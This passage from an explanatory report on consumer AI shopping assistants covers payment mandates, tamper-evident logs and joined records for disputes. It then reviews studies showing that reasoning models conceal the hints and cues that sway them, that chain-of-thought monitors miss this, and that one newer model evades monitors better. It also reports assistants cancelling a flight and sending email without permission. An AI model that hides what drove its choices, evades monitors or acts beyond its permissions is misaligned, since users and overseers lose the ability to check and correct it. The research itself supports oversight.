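Like AP2, Verifiable Intent shows each company only the fields it needs. The signed document contains fingerprints of the hidden fields, each calculated from the field and a random value. To reveal a field, the assistant sends it with its random value, and the recipient recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. Merchant A could confirm that it was on the user's list of approved merchants without learning that merchant B was too. The random value stops A from identifying B by calculating fingerprints for likely names.

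Mastercard's specification separates limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. An instruction like "no peanuts" would presumably be descriptive. The signed record could then help in a dispute by proving that the user gave the instruction, but the wrong meal could still pass the checks.

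### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles permission more simply. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it as a standard for checkout by AI agents, in contrast to AP2's signed mandates. In the original version, the user confirms the order in the chat, and a payment company then issues a token limited to one merchant, a maximum amount and a short period.

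The token protects well against overcharging. With a token for $91, A couldn't take $200. But the user doesn't sign anything, so proof of what they confirmed depends on the assistant provider's records, and the merchant has to trust that the provider asked the user.

### Adoption by late 2026

OpenAI launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol with a checkout in ChatGPT for purchases from US sellers on Etsy, so the protocol had real shoppers from the start. The launch is weak evidence of how many merchants use the protocol a year later.

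AP2 has many supporters but little confirmed use. Lumar's *AP2*, a page the website-analysis company last checked on 28 July 2026, reports early pilots but "no verified third-party production deployment". Aviv and colleagues, whose analysis appeared in August, built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) supports AP2 only as an optional extension. According to the August version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension takes effect only if both the business and the assistant's platform declare support.

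Verifiable Intent was still a draft (version 0.1) in April. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, published in March, Fourez (2026) promised that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the coming months. Fourez also quoted endorsements from payment companies including Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay, but these don't show that any of the companies had deployed it.

Google and Mastercard have since handed both schemes to the FIDO Alliance. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the donation as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform and speed up its adoption. The Alliance has announced that work has begun. A user who disputes a dinner order in December 2026 will probably still have to rely on a chat and a payment approval, without a mandate.

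### What a valid mandate leaves open

A valid mandate proves that someone with control of the signing key approved its terms and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the terms captured what the user meant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that proving a person understood and intended a particular result is an open problem, and argues that more cryptography can't solve it. *AI Identity* (2026) calls it a "category error" to believe that a cryptographically correct record must also have the right meaning.

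In the dinner example, the assistant drafts the mandate, so the same model that interprets "under $80" also writes the limit. If it misinterprets the phrase and allows $95, the signature protects the wrong limit from being changed.

AP2 partly addresses this. When the user will be away, the assistant must first tell the user what it thinks it should buy, and the user must approve this with, for example, a biometric check. This works if the wording is specific. The user would probably object to "Up to $95, including fees", but "dinner within your budget" would hide the assistant's guess.

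The user may also approve without reading. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) cites research on warning fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them automatically. AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm a purchase when the request is unclear. This is sensible for an unusual order, but if every merchant did it routinely, each confirmation would be weaker evidence.

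A mandate also doesn't show that the assistant chose well within the limits. A mandate for up to $95 would cover the sponsored dinner even if a better one cost $50. The designers reply that the limits cap the damage from a bad choice. This is a real benefit, but the user may reasonably expect more from an assistant than a capped loss. *RAILS* (2026) describes a purchase where a Verifiable Intent chain passes every check, with an approved merchant and a price below the $60 ceiling, but the transaction doesn't deliver what the user delegated.

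Bhatia and Neuman consider Verifiable Intent's engineering sound but its name misleading. Software can check afterwards whether a purchase stayed under a limit, but nobody can check the user's state of mind in the same way, and what users report later depends partly on how things turned out. A user whose dinner came late may sincerely remember meaning the $80 limit to include fees. In its technical description, Mastercard promises only evidence that the assistant acted within the scope the user delegated. Fourez's announcement goes further and presents the scheme as an answer to how we can know that an assistant is doing "exactly what we asked".

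Bhatia and Neuman propose that systems report whether an action passes or fails the rules, and separately estimate how well it matches the user's intent. They admit that nobody has a reliable measure of intent to calibrate the estimate against. For a dinner order, asking the user "Does $80 include fees?" would be easier and more useful than a score. Their proposal makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo, where they would require more confidence before the assistant goes ahead.

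### Permissions without a payment

Several of the complaints about Instinct involved no purchase. The user whose flight Instinct reportedly cancelled had given it permission to look up the terms. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent has a ready-made mandate for cancelling. A restaurant reservation may be free when the assistant makes it, so there may be no checkout to approve, but the restaurant can charge $200 later if nobody comes. A payment mandate also doesn't cover the unapproved email to Katie Jacobs Stanton's contact. A draft submitted to the IETF describes Verifiable Intent's limits as covering only what an assistant may buy and how it may pay.

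AP2's designers reply that their model could apply beyond payments, and the protocol lets others define new types of mandate. An airline could require a cancellation mandate with the booking number and the smallest refund the passenger will accept. A restaurant could ask for one that states the no-show fee. These mandates would be useful, perhaps more so than another record of a $76 dinner payment, because a lost flight is harder to replace than $76.

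But a mandate protects the user only if the service asks for it. An assistant signed in to the airline's website as the passenger can press the ordinary cancel button, and the airline will process the request like any other.

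## Joining several companies' records into one account

Anyone who investigates a bad order has to combine records from companies that each handled part of it, whether or not a service asked for a mandate. The investigator may be a support desk, a bank's disputes team or a consumer body, and usually starts with a chat, an order number and a charge.

### Luitel's five conditions

Luitel, whose shirt example showed that three accurate records can leave a dispute open, lists five conditions for an account that would settle it.

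1. The assistant provider signs a record that binds the user's account, the assistant that acted at that time and the task.
2. The task has its own limits, in a form that other companies' software can enforce, and the user approves them before the assistant starts. For the shirt, the limits would be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and pass no buying power to another agent. The provider also keeps the user's original words, so that an investigator can compare the two.
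3. A shared reference links the records of every company in the transaction.
4. The merchant checks the limits before each action. A ban on buying then stops the sale even if the assistant's access token allows checkout.
5. Each company keeps tamper-evident records.

The merchant's check would have prevented the shirt order, whereas linkage and tamper evidence only help people explain an order afterwards. A payment mandate already covers much of the binding and the limits. Linkage is less developed, because a trace usually stops at the first outside service.

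Luitel also wants the user to get a plain-language receipt. For the shirt, it might report that the assistant searched three shops and tried to check out at one, which refused because the user hadn't allowed a purchase. Most users would find that more helpful than a trace.

### The task reference

Luitel links the records with a task reference, which the provider creates for one job and sends with every request. It resembles a trace identifier, but each company stores it in the order or payment record, which usually lasts longer than an engineer's trace. The reference contains no name, account number or other direct identifier.

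Permission to act comes from the provider's signed record, which contains the reference and the limits the user approved. The reference alone gives no permission, because Service A, the restaurant and the payment company would all have copies of it in their logs, where many employees could read it and otherwise use it to place orders. If the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, it passes on the reference too, and the original limits still apply.

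Luitel wants the reference to be short-lived and visible only to companies taking part in the task, because even a random number can link a person's activity at different services. If a provider used the same number for a month, two services could compare records and find that the same person had used both. "Short-lived" has to mean that the assistant stops sending the number when the task ends, because the companies still need to keep it in their records for use in disputes. A hotel booking made in January and cancelled in August would probably have two references, which the investigator could connect through the hotel's booking number.

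### The reconstruction procedure

The first step below comes from Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which adapts the methods of financial auditors to AI agents.

1. Fix the question. Zhao asks for four things before anyone reads a record: the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the matter (with the name of whoever writes each one), and the way to decide. "Did the assistant ruin my dinner?" is too vague. "Did the assistant place any order for this task with a total charge of $80 or more?" has an answer.
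2. List the parties, including companies the user never dealt with directly, such as the courier.
3. Secure the records that expire soonest, usually web server logs and search results. Whether a company has to hand them over is a legal question.
4. Match the records on the task reference.
5. Where a record lacks the reference, fall back on the order number, and then on the amount and time.
6. Correct for clock differences, using pairs of events that can only have happened in one order.
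7. Put the events in sequence.
8. Mark each link as proven, probable or missing.

A link counts as proven here if two companies' records share an identifier and agree on the details. It is probable if the details fit but another explanation remains, or if only one company recorded the event. It is missing if no record of it exists or nobody can obtain the record.

A missing record does not prove misconduct. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an office agent is allowed to send an email only if a person has approved it. For one email, the agent's log has no identifier to match, and a storage migration has destroyed the approval log for that hour. Zhao marks the case "undecidable", because the approval may have existed. The investigator should report the lost log as a separate failing.

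### The dinner order, joined

In these invented records, every company that took part has stored the task reference, t-58d2. Each company's times come from its own clock.

| Holder | Time | Entry | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 17:40 | User asks for dinner for four by 19:00, under $80, no peanuts | t-58d2 |
| Provider | 17:41 | Search sent to A, three restaurants returned | t-58d2 |
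| Provider | 17:41 | Search sent to B three times, no answer | t-58d2 |
| Provider | 17:41 | Menu page read at restaurant site C | t-58d2 |
| Provider | 17:42 | Order sent to A with the note "no peanuts" | t-58d2, A-5521 |
| Service A | 17:41 | Search answered; first result sponsored, delivery quoted for 18:50 | t-58d2 |
| Service A | 17:42 | Order passed to restaurant: food $76, fees $15, "no peanuts" | t-58d2, A-5521 |
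| Card issuer | 17:42 | $91.00 approved for Service A | t-58d2 |
| Restaurant | 17:20 | Order received, "no peanuts" | t-58d2, A-5521 |
| Restaurant | 18:40 | Food ready | t-58d2, A-5521 |
| Service A | 19:04 | Courier collects the food | t-58d2, A-5521 |
| Service A | 19:25 | Courier delivers the food | t-58d2, A-5521 |

The restaurant's clock is at least 22 minutes slow, because it shows the order arriving 22 minutes before A sent it. It can't be more than 24 minutes slow, because the kitchen marked the food ready at 18:40 on that clock and the courier collected it at 19:04. The food was therefore ready between 19:02 and 19:04. Without the correction, the investigator would think the food had sat on the counter for 24 minutes and would blame the courier.

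| Link or fact | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this task | Provider and A share the reference and order number | Proven |
| The $91 charge paid for this order | Issuer and A share the reference and agree on the amount | Proven |
| The peanut note reached the restaurant | Provider, A and the restaurant all recorded it | Proven |
| The food was still in the kitchen at 19:00 | Restaurant's corrected time and A's collection time | Proven |
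| The assistant tried to search B | Provider's record only | Probable |
| B received the search | No record | Missing |
| The user approved a total of $91 | No record | Missing |

The delay is now mostly explained, since the food wasn't ready until after the quoted delivery time. To decide whether the kitchen was slow or A's estimate was unrealistic, the investigator would need to know how much preparation time the restaurant had asked for. The price complaint still depends on what "under $80" meant.

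The timeout at B appears only in the provider's record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a format for agents' logs, includes "timeout" as a standard outcome, so a provider can record that B didn't respond. But B's log would also be empty if the provider had never contacted B, and a provider that earned a commission from A might have a reason not to.

### The same records without the reference

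If nobody had stored t-58d2, the order number would still connect the provider, A and the restaurant. Other links would become guesses.

| Link | What is left to match | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's order and A's order | Order number | Proven |
| A's order and the restaurant's order | Order number | Proven |
| A's order and the card charge | $91.00, A's name, 17:42 | Probable |
| The provider's search and A's search | User's account, 17:41 | Probable |
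| The order and the user's request at 17:40 | Time, contents and the provider's own records | Probable |

The match with the card charge is strong in this case, but it would weaken if the user had added a tip or if A had charged the card twice. Duplicate orders are especially hard to match. If A's reply to the first order got lost, the provider would have no order number for it, and two $91 orders placed forty seconds apart would look almost the same.

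Losing the link between the order and the user's request matters most. Suppose the user also has a standing instruction to order dinner every Friday, without peanuts and for up to $100. Order A-5521 could then belong to either instruction, and the assistant broke the $80 limit only if the order belongs to tonight's. The order number identifies the purchase but not the instruction behind it, and the same problem arises with Luitel's shirt.

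### How a hash chain reveals a change

Joining records is of little use if a company can rewrite its own before handing them over. In a hash chain, each log entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, like the fingerprint that ties a mandate to a basket. Sharif's draft defines this as:

```
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256( record(N-1) )
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, the kind of calculation that produces such fingerprints. Part of the provider's log might look like this, with invented four-digit fingerprints in place of the real 64-digit ones:

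| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search sent to A | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Search sent to B, no answer | 3fa1 | c07e |
| 3 | Order sent to A | c07e | 58b9 |
| 4 | A reports delivery | 58b9 | e214 |

Suppose the provider later changes entry 2 to "B had no restaurants available". The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, 91d4, but entry 3 still contains the old one, c07e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

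The provider could also recalculate entries 3 and 4. The new chain would be consistent, but it would no longer end in e214, so people can detect the change only if someone outside the company has kept e214.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain by tampering with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The chain revealed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. The last entry can be the one in dispute, for example when a task ends with a cancelled flight.

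### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

A provider with millions of users can't ask an outsider to keep a fingerprint for every entry. A Merkle tree reduces a batch of entries to a single fingerprint. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and calculates a new one for each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, called the root, remains.

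For a batch of four entries with fingerprints h1 to h4, the calculation is:

```
h12  = hash(h1, h2)
h34  = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(h12, h34)
```

To prove that the third entry was in the batch, the provider reveals that entry, h4 and h12. The investigator recalculates the root and compares it with the copy an outsider holds. The investigator never sees the other three entries, which could belong to other customers. The proof stays small as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result that a log of 80 million events needs about 3 kilobytes of proof.

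Adding Merkle trees allowed Bindschaedler and colleagues to detect changes to the last entry too. They still couldn't detect a fork, in which a company keeps two different but internally consistent logs and shows one to the customer and the other to the bank. Comparing the logs with roots published outside the company revealed all ten forks in their test.

A root can be put in several places. A timestamp authority, following the RFC 3161 standard, signs the fingerprint together with the current time without seeing the entries. A transparency log, like the public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, lets anyone check that an entry is present. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks. They admit that a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler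 when the parties can agree on one in advance. A delivery service and an assistant provider that already have a direct connection can probably do so. An outside company should run the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the operator still requires people to trust the operator.

These protections add little processing time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 millionths of a second to record an event with full protection, compared with 20 for plain logging. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Their main tests used artificial events, but they also found little slowdown when they replayed five real sessions of a coding agent.

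The user could also hold some of the evidence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a QR-code receipt that remained readable in 97% of tests with screenshots and cropping. However, checking the receipt requires a secret key, so the user needs the company that issued it, or someone else with the key, to do so.

### Entries that are false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the company wrote, including its mistakes and lies. If the provider had falsely recorded "B had no restaurants available" at 17:41, the chain would have protected that entry just as well as a true one. If the provider had left B out, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

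Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with coding agents in *Hearsay*. They made the program that runs an agent and writes its log omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The program's own hash chain passed every check on all 28 logs.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal changes to a log. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, a panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. One AI model did better, flagging 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones.

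To find what a program's log had left out, invented or changed, Dai and colleagues compared it with a second record that the program couldn't edit. This record covered the messages between the program and the model, and the processes the program started. They checked the two against each other in both directions, much as a provider can check its trace against a gateway log. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about additions or changes in 84 unaltered logs. It also found real omissions in 15 of those 84 logs, all from one widely used program that silently dropped some of the model's requests.

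These were coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so the success rates may not apply to shopping. The method should still work there, because A and the card issuer already keep their own records of a purchase. Contacts that only the provider recorded, such as the failed search at B, lack the advantage of a second record.

Two companies' records can also agree because one copied the other's mistake. If company A's delivery estimate was false, the provider's log will contain the same false estimate, and the match proves only that A sent it. Dai and colleagues built a similar case, in which the program changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The record of messages contained the false pass, and only the separate record of the test process showed that the test had failed.

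Zhao's distinction between disproving a claim and confirming one is useful in consumer disputes. One confirmed order over the limit disproves a claim that the assistant stayed within it. But the provider's records alone can't confirm that the assistant contacted only A, B and C, because they would look the same if it had also made an unrecorded fourth contact.

### Designs and draft standards in 2026

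*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a system with three layers. The first captures events from existing software, the second stores them in a hash chain, and the third lets auditors search and check them. Each record includes a time, an event type, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. The system also records human decisions, such as who approved a new model and on what conditions.

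That design mainly covers how companies develop and run models, but it could also help in investigating the dinner order. If many users complained that "under $80" no longer included fees, the trail could show whether the provider had changed the model or its instructions that week. Ojewale and colleagues also propose signed pointers for companies that can't share their full logs. Service A could publish a signed reference to its order record, with a fingerprint, and keep the courier's details private until an investigator needed them.

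Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version and report that adding it takes only modest effort, but they give no measurements of speed, storage or detection. Tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues show that replaying a plain chain doesn't reveal the removal of its newest entries, although Ojewale and colleagues suggest that replaying would reveal a shortened log. Ojewale and colleagues also note that a trail establishes the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another.

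Several drafts at the IETF would standardise such records. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, start from a consumer problem. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and has no way to tell which agent was at fault. In their design, each party records its own actions under a shared identifier. An action record for the dinner, adapted from their example, could look like this:

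```
{
  "event_id": "act-004",
  "trace_id": "t-58d2",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T17:42:03Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "assistant-12" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "user-907" },
  "action": { "type": "api_call", "target": "service-a",
              "operation": "place_order" }
}
```

Unlike an order number, the `parent_id` leads to the record of the user's request. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the companies collude.

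Sharif's draft covers timing in more detail. It distinguishes records written before an action from those written afterwards, and requires a refusal to be recorded before the action would have taken place, because a company could otherwise invent the refusal later. Another draft at the IETF pairs a signed record of the authorised request with a record of the request the software sent. In the shirt case, comparing the two would show whether anyone had authorised the checkout.

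The drafts differ on who should write the records. Sharif lets an agent with weak identity credentials write its own log but recommends an independent recorder for other agents. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs each entry, so the agent can't forge its own history. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the agent's operator sign the records and an independent custodian keep them. For consumers, the custodian should be independent of the assistant's provider as well as the assistant, because the dispute may be with the provider.

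The contents of an order get less attention. Sharif forbids raw inputs in the log and stores only a fingerprint of the values sent. Zhao notes that a more advanced IETF draft on agent identity requires a log to include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. Leaving out such details protects privacy, but a record of "no peanuts" would exist only if the provider kept the order's contents somewhere else. The fingerprint could then show that nobody had changed them.

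Deleting entries also conflicts with keeping the record tamper-evident. Under Sharif's draft, when a user asks a company to erase personal data, the company replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the old fingerprint, so the chain can still be checked. A company could misuse this to remove an embarrassing entry, although the tombstone would show that an entry had been there and when it was deleted.

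None of these drafts is a finished standard. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final draft stage in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September. According to Luitel, the US standards agency NIST plans to start with agents that work inside organisations and may consider consumer agents later.

### The tracking objection

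A shared identifier lets companies connect records that they couldn't connect before. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a clinic appointment and a hotel nearby. If both bookings have the same identifier, the hotel and the clinic could find out that they share a customer, and an advertising company that obtained both sets of records could work out why that customer was travelling. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifiers can also reveal the size of a task and which agents worked on it earlier.

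Luitel's limits don't help within a single job, and the clinic and the hotel are both part of the same job. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only an approved auditor can read it. A company could also replace the details of earlier steps with a meaningless code before passing a request on, and keep the key.

Giving each company a separate identifier is probably the best default for consumers, but it makes the investigator more dependent on the assistant provider. The clinic would have one number and the hotel another, and only the provider's list would show that they belong to the same job. In a dispute with the provider, that list is evidence from an interested party. When the job ends, the provider could send a timestamp authority a cryptographic hash of the list combined with a random value. The authority would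 learn nothing about the bookings, and an investigator could detect any later change to the list.

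## What the assistant's own explanation of a choice is worth

Joined records can establish that the assistant ordered the sponsored dinner, but not why it picked that one. The natural next step is to ask the assistant, which will almost always give an answer. How useful that answer is depends partly on what the user means by "why".

### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose service A's reply to the search listed these restaurants:

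| Position | Restaurant | Food | Quoted delivery | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r-318 | $76 | 18:50 | Sponsored |
| 2 | r-204 | $58 | 18:55 | None |
| 3 | r-377 | $49 | 19:20 | None |

The assistant orders from r-318. The next morning the user asks why, and it answers, "It had the earliest delivery time."

The user may want a justification, meaning the instruction or rule that made the choice acceptable. r-318 met the 19:00 deadline, and it met the price limit if "under $80" covers only the food. But r-204 also met both conditions and cost $18 less, so the user's instructions allowed r-318 but gave no reason to prefer it to r-204.

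Or the user may want to know about the process that led the model to choose r-318. Perhaps this model tends to take the first acceptable item on a list, in which case it would have ordered from r-204 if A had listed it first.

The user gets an explanation that the model writes after making the choice. In this case, the explanation is right that the restaurant has the earliest of the three delivery times, 18:50, but wrong about how the model chose it. A user who checks the delivery times will find that they match the explanation, and may trust it more as a result.

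Looking at the justification can usually settle a claim that the assistant broke the price limit. A complaint that the assistant favours advertisers is about the process, so showing that the order met every condition doesn't answer it. Wang and colleagues note that two quite different runs can leave the same supporting evidence, so that evidence alone can't show how an agent reached its result.

### What a decision record should contain

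A decision record preserves the options and rules as they stood when the assistant chose. For the dinner it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Can software fill it in without trusting the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Options returned | r-318, r-204 and r-377 from A; no answer from B | Yes, from the replies |
| Attributes as shown | Prices, delivery times and positions at 17:41 | Yes, from A's reply |
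| Sponsored labels | r-318 | Yes, if A sends the label |
| Commissions | 4% from A on any order | Yes, from the provider's contracts |
| Stated preferences | The user's message, word for word | Yes |
| Inferred preferences | "$80 covers the food only" | No, the model made this guess |
| Options discarded, and the rule | r-377, arrives after 19:00 | Only if ordinary code applied the rule |
| Model and prompt version | Identifiers of both | Yes |
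| Option taken | r-318 | Yes, from the order |
| Reason for preferring r-318 to r-204 | "Earliest delivery" | No |

The price in the record should be $76, because A hadn't yet added the $15 in fees when the model chose. The commission entry should also note whether the model's input included the 4% figure. If it didn't, the model can't have used the figure when it chose. But the provider may still have put instructions that favour A in the prompt, the standing text it gives the model with every task. A prompt's version number is useful only while the provider keeps the text of that version.

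Copying is harder when the assistant reads a web page. Software can save the page, but turning it into a list of options may require a model, and a small grey "Ad" label is easy to lose in that conversion.

How reliable the entry for r-377 is depends on how the provider built the assistant. If the model itself passed over r-377, "arrives after 19:00" is only the model's explanation and may not be the actual reason. But the model could first turn the request into conditions and leave ordinary code to remove every option that fails one. The code can then log the rule that removed r-377.

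Code could also make the final choice, for example by taking the cheapest remaining restaurant, r-204. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier method in which the model translates a question into a program and the program produces the answer. This guarantees that the explanation is accurate, but Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions. No simple program can, for example, pick a restaurant that the user's parents would like.

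The model will therefore keep making some choices itself, and the decision record should mark which entries software copied and which the model supplied. The last row is the hardest to fill, and its most promising source is the text many models write before they answer.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This has an advantage over an explanation given later, because the model writes it before acting. Researchers have spent several years testing whether it reflects what drove the answer.

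The best-known test is Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. As Young describes the method, researchers inserted six kinds of hints into multiple-choice exam questions. In Young's own version, a model first answers a question without help, then gets the same question with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily a more honest one.

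Both models are now old. Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Some of this large apparent improvement comes from the method. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the newer scoring was more generous. Within Young's study, a second way of scoring the same reasoning raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but in every version of the test, models used hints that they didn't mention.

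Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final answer matters more for consumers, who mostly see the answer. Young counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Everyday choices and preferences found in email

Everyday choices between two options, such as which flight to book or how to pay, are closer to shopping than exam questions are. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested such choices in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They recorded each model's choice, then added a passing remark that counted against that choice, for instance that people had criticised the airline's labour practices. Across seven models, mostly from 2025, the remark reversed between 31% and 53% of choices, depending on the model.

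A second model then read the reasoning behind each reversed choice. Although the researchers told this monitor exactly which remark to look for, it found signs of the remark's influence in only 16% of cases on average. In a matching version, the user told the model to act on the remark and hide that it had. The monitor caught 62% of those cases, because the models tended to write about the instruction.

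If a provider told its assistant to favour sponsors and not mention it, the instruction would probably show up in the assistant's reasoning fairly often. But if a "Sponsored" label or a place at the top of the list merely influences the choice, the reasoning may well include only price and delivery time.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland added an instruction to concentrate on practical factors such as price, timing and convenience. The models reversed their choices almost as often as before, but the monitor now detected the cause in only 5% of cases. This should worry providers who use such instructions to keep their assistants sensible, because the instruction made the reasoning look more practical but did little to prevent the reversals.

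Shopping assistants also pick up preferences from places other than the user's message, such as old receipts or email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 downloadable models the same preference in two ways, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then measured how often the answer followed the preference while the reasoning contained no decision to do so:

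```
silent use = F × (1 − S)

F = share of all answers that follow the preference
S = share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision
```

Silent use is the share of all answers that follow the preference without the reasoning stating the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, silent use is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. On all 15 models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, silent use was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference arrived through a tool. Asking a model to name its sources narrowed the gap on seven models but widened it on four.

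Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps an outside reader. They asked another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify the answers that had followed a preference. Given one answer that had and one that had not, it would rank them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning accounted for one or two of those percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

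The questions in this experiment were about topics such as politics and ethics, and the researchers wrote the tool calls in advance, so the effects may differ in size for dinner orders. Their direction is still a reason to doubt the "inferred preferences" row of a decision record, because an assistant infers many of those preferences from this kind of material.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small programs trained to detect a fact from a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a monitor that read all of the reasoning. In such cases, the hint has apparently affected the model, or is about to, by the time the explanation begins.

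### The newest models

A newer model's reasoning can reveal less than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, controls the contents of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning.

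These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, an instruction that ordinary consumer requests don't include. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can behave better while its reasoning becomes less useful as evidence, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. Anthropic likewise describes Mythos 5.1, one of its Claude models, as among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

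### When written reasoning is worth reading

Despite these results, many researchers want to preserve written reasoning and keep using it. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues consider it effective for detecting misbehaviour, though possibly fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* presents 13 evaluations for tracking how informative the reasoning remains, and urges the industry to preserve it for as long as possible. A monitor can work without a perfect transcript of the model's computation, as long as the text differs often enough between good and bad behaviour.

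Written reasoning is most dependable when the model can't do the task without it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting the remark about the airline into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One company operated the airline under licence and hired a second for ground handling, and the second had been fined for withholding overtime pay. The model had to connect these facts to act on the remark, and it usually did so in writing. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the remarks they could split this way, and from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5.

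The monitor still missed about half the cases. Stronger models could also work through longer chains before they had to write anything down. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had to start writing at 15 links, and the others at six. As models improve, they may handle more of a purchase without any written steps.

Necessity doesn't fully explain this, though. When the same models chose a software library for a programming task, the monitor detected the remark's influence in 93% of cases, even though the models didn't need to reason through a chain of facts to act on it. So a provider has to test restaurant orders directly rather than assume a detection rate from results on another task.

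A model planning a trip with two connections, baggage fees and a budget in another currency probably has to write out the sums, and an investigator can check them. It can pick one of three dinners without writing anything an investigator could use. What the reasoning contains is also better evidence than what it lacks. If the model wrote "The first one is an ad but it will do", that would be strong evidence of how the assistant chose, while reasoning that doesn't mention the ad proves very little.

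That is a good argument for saving the reasoning with the decision record, marked as the model's own text, and against training the model to produce more presentable reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite earlier work that found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning teaches it to obscure what it is doing. An assistant penalized for writing "sponsored" might stop using the word but still order from the sponsor.

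Users and outside investigators often can't read the full reasoning. For the Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic's programming interface returned only a summary, so the monitor in the airline experiment had to rely on that. A summary could easily omit a half-sentence about an ad, which may be what an investigator needs. Providers have some reason to withhold the full reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models, but they could store it and produce it in a dispute.

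### Asking the assistant afterwards

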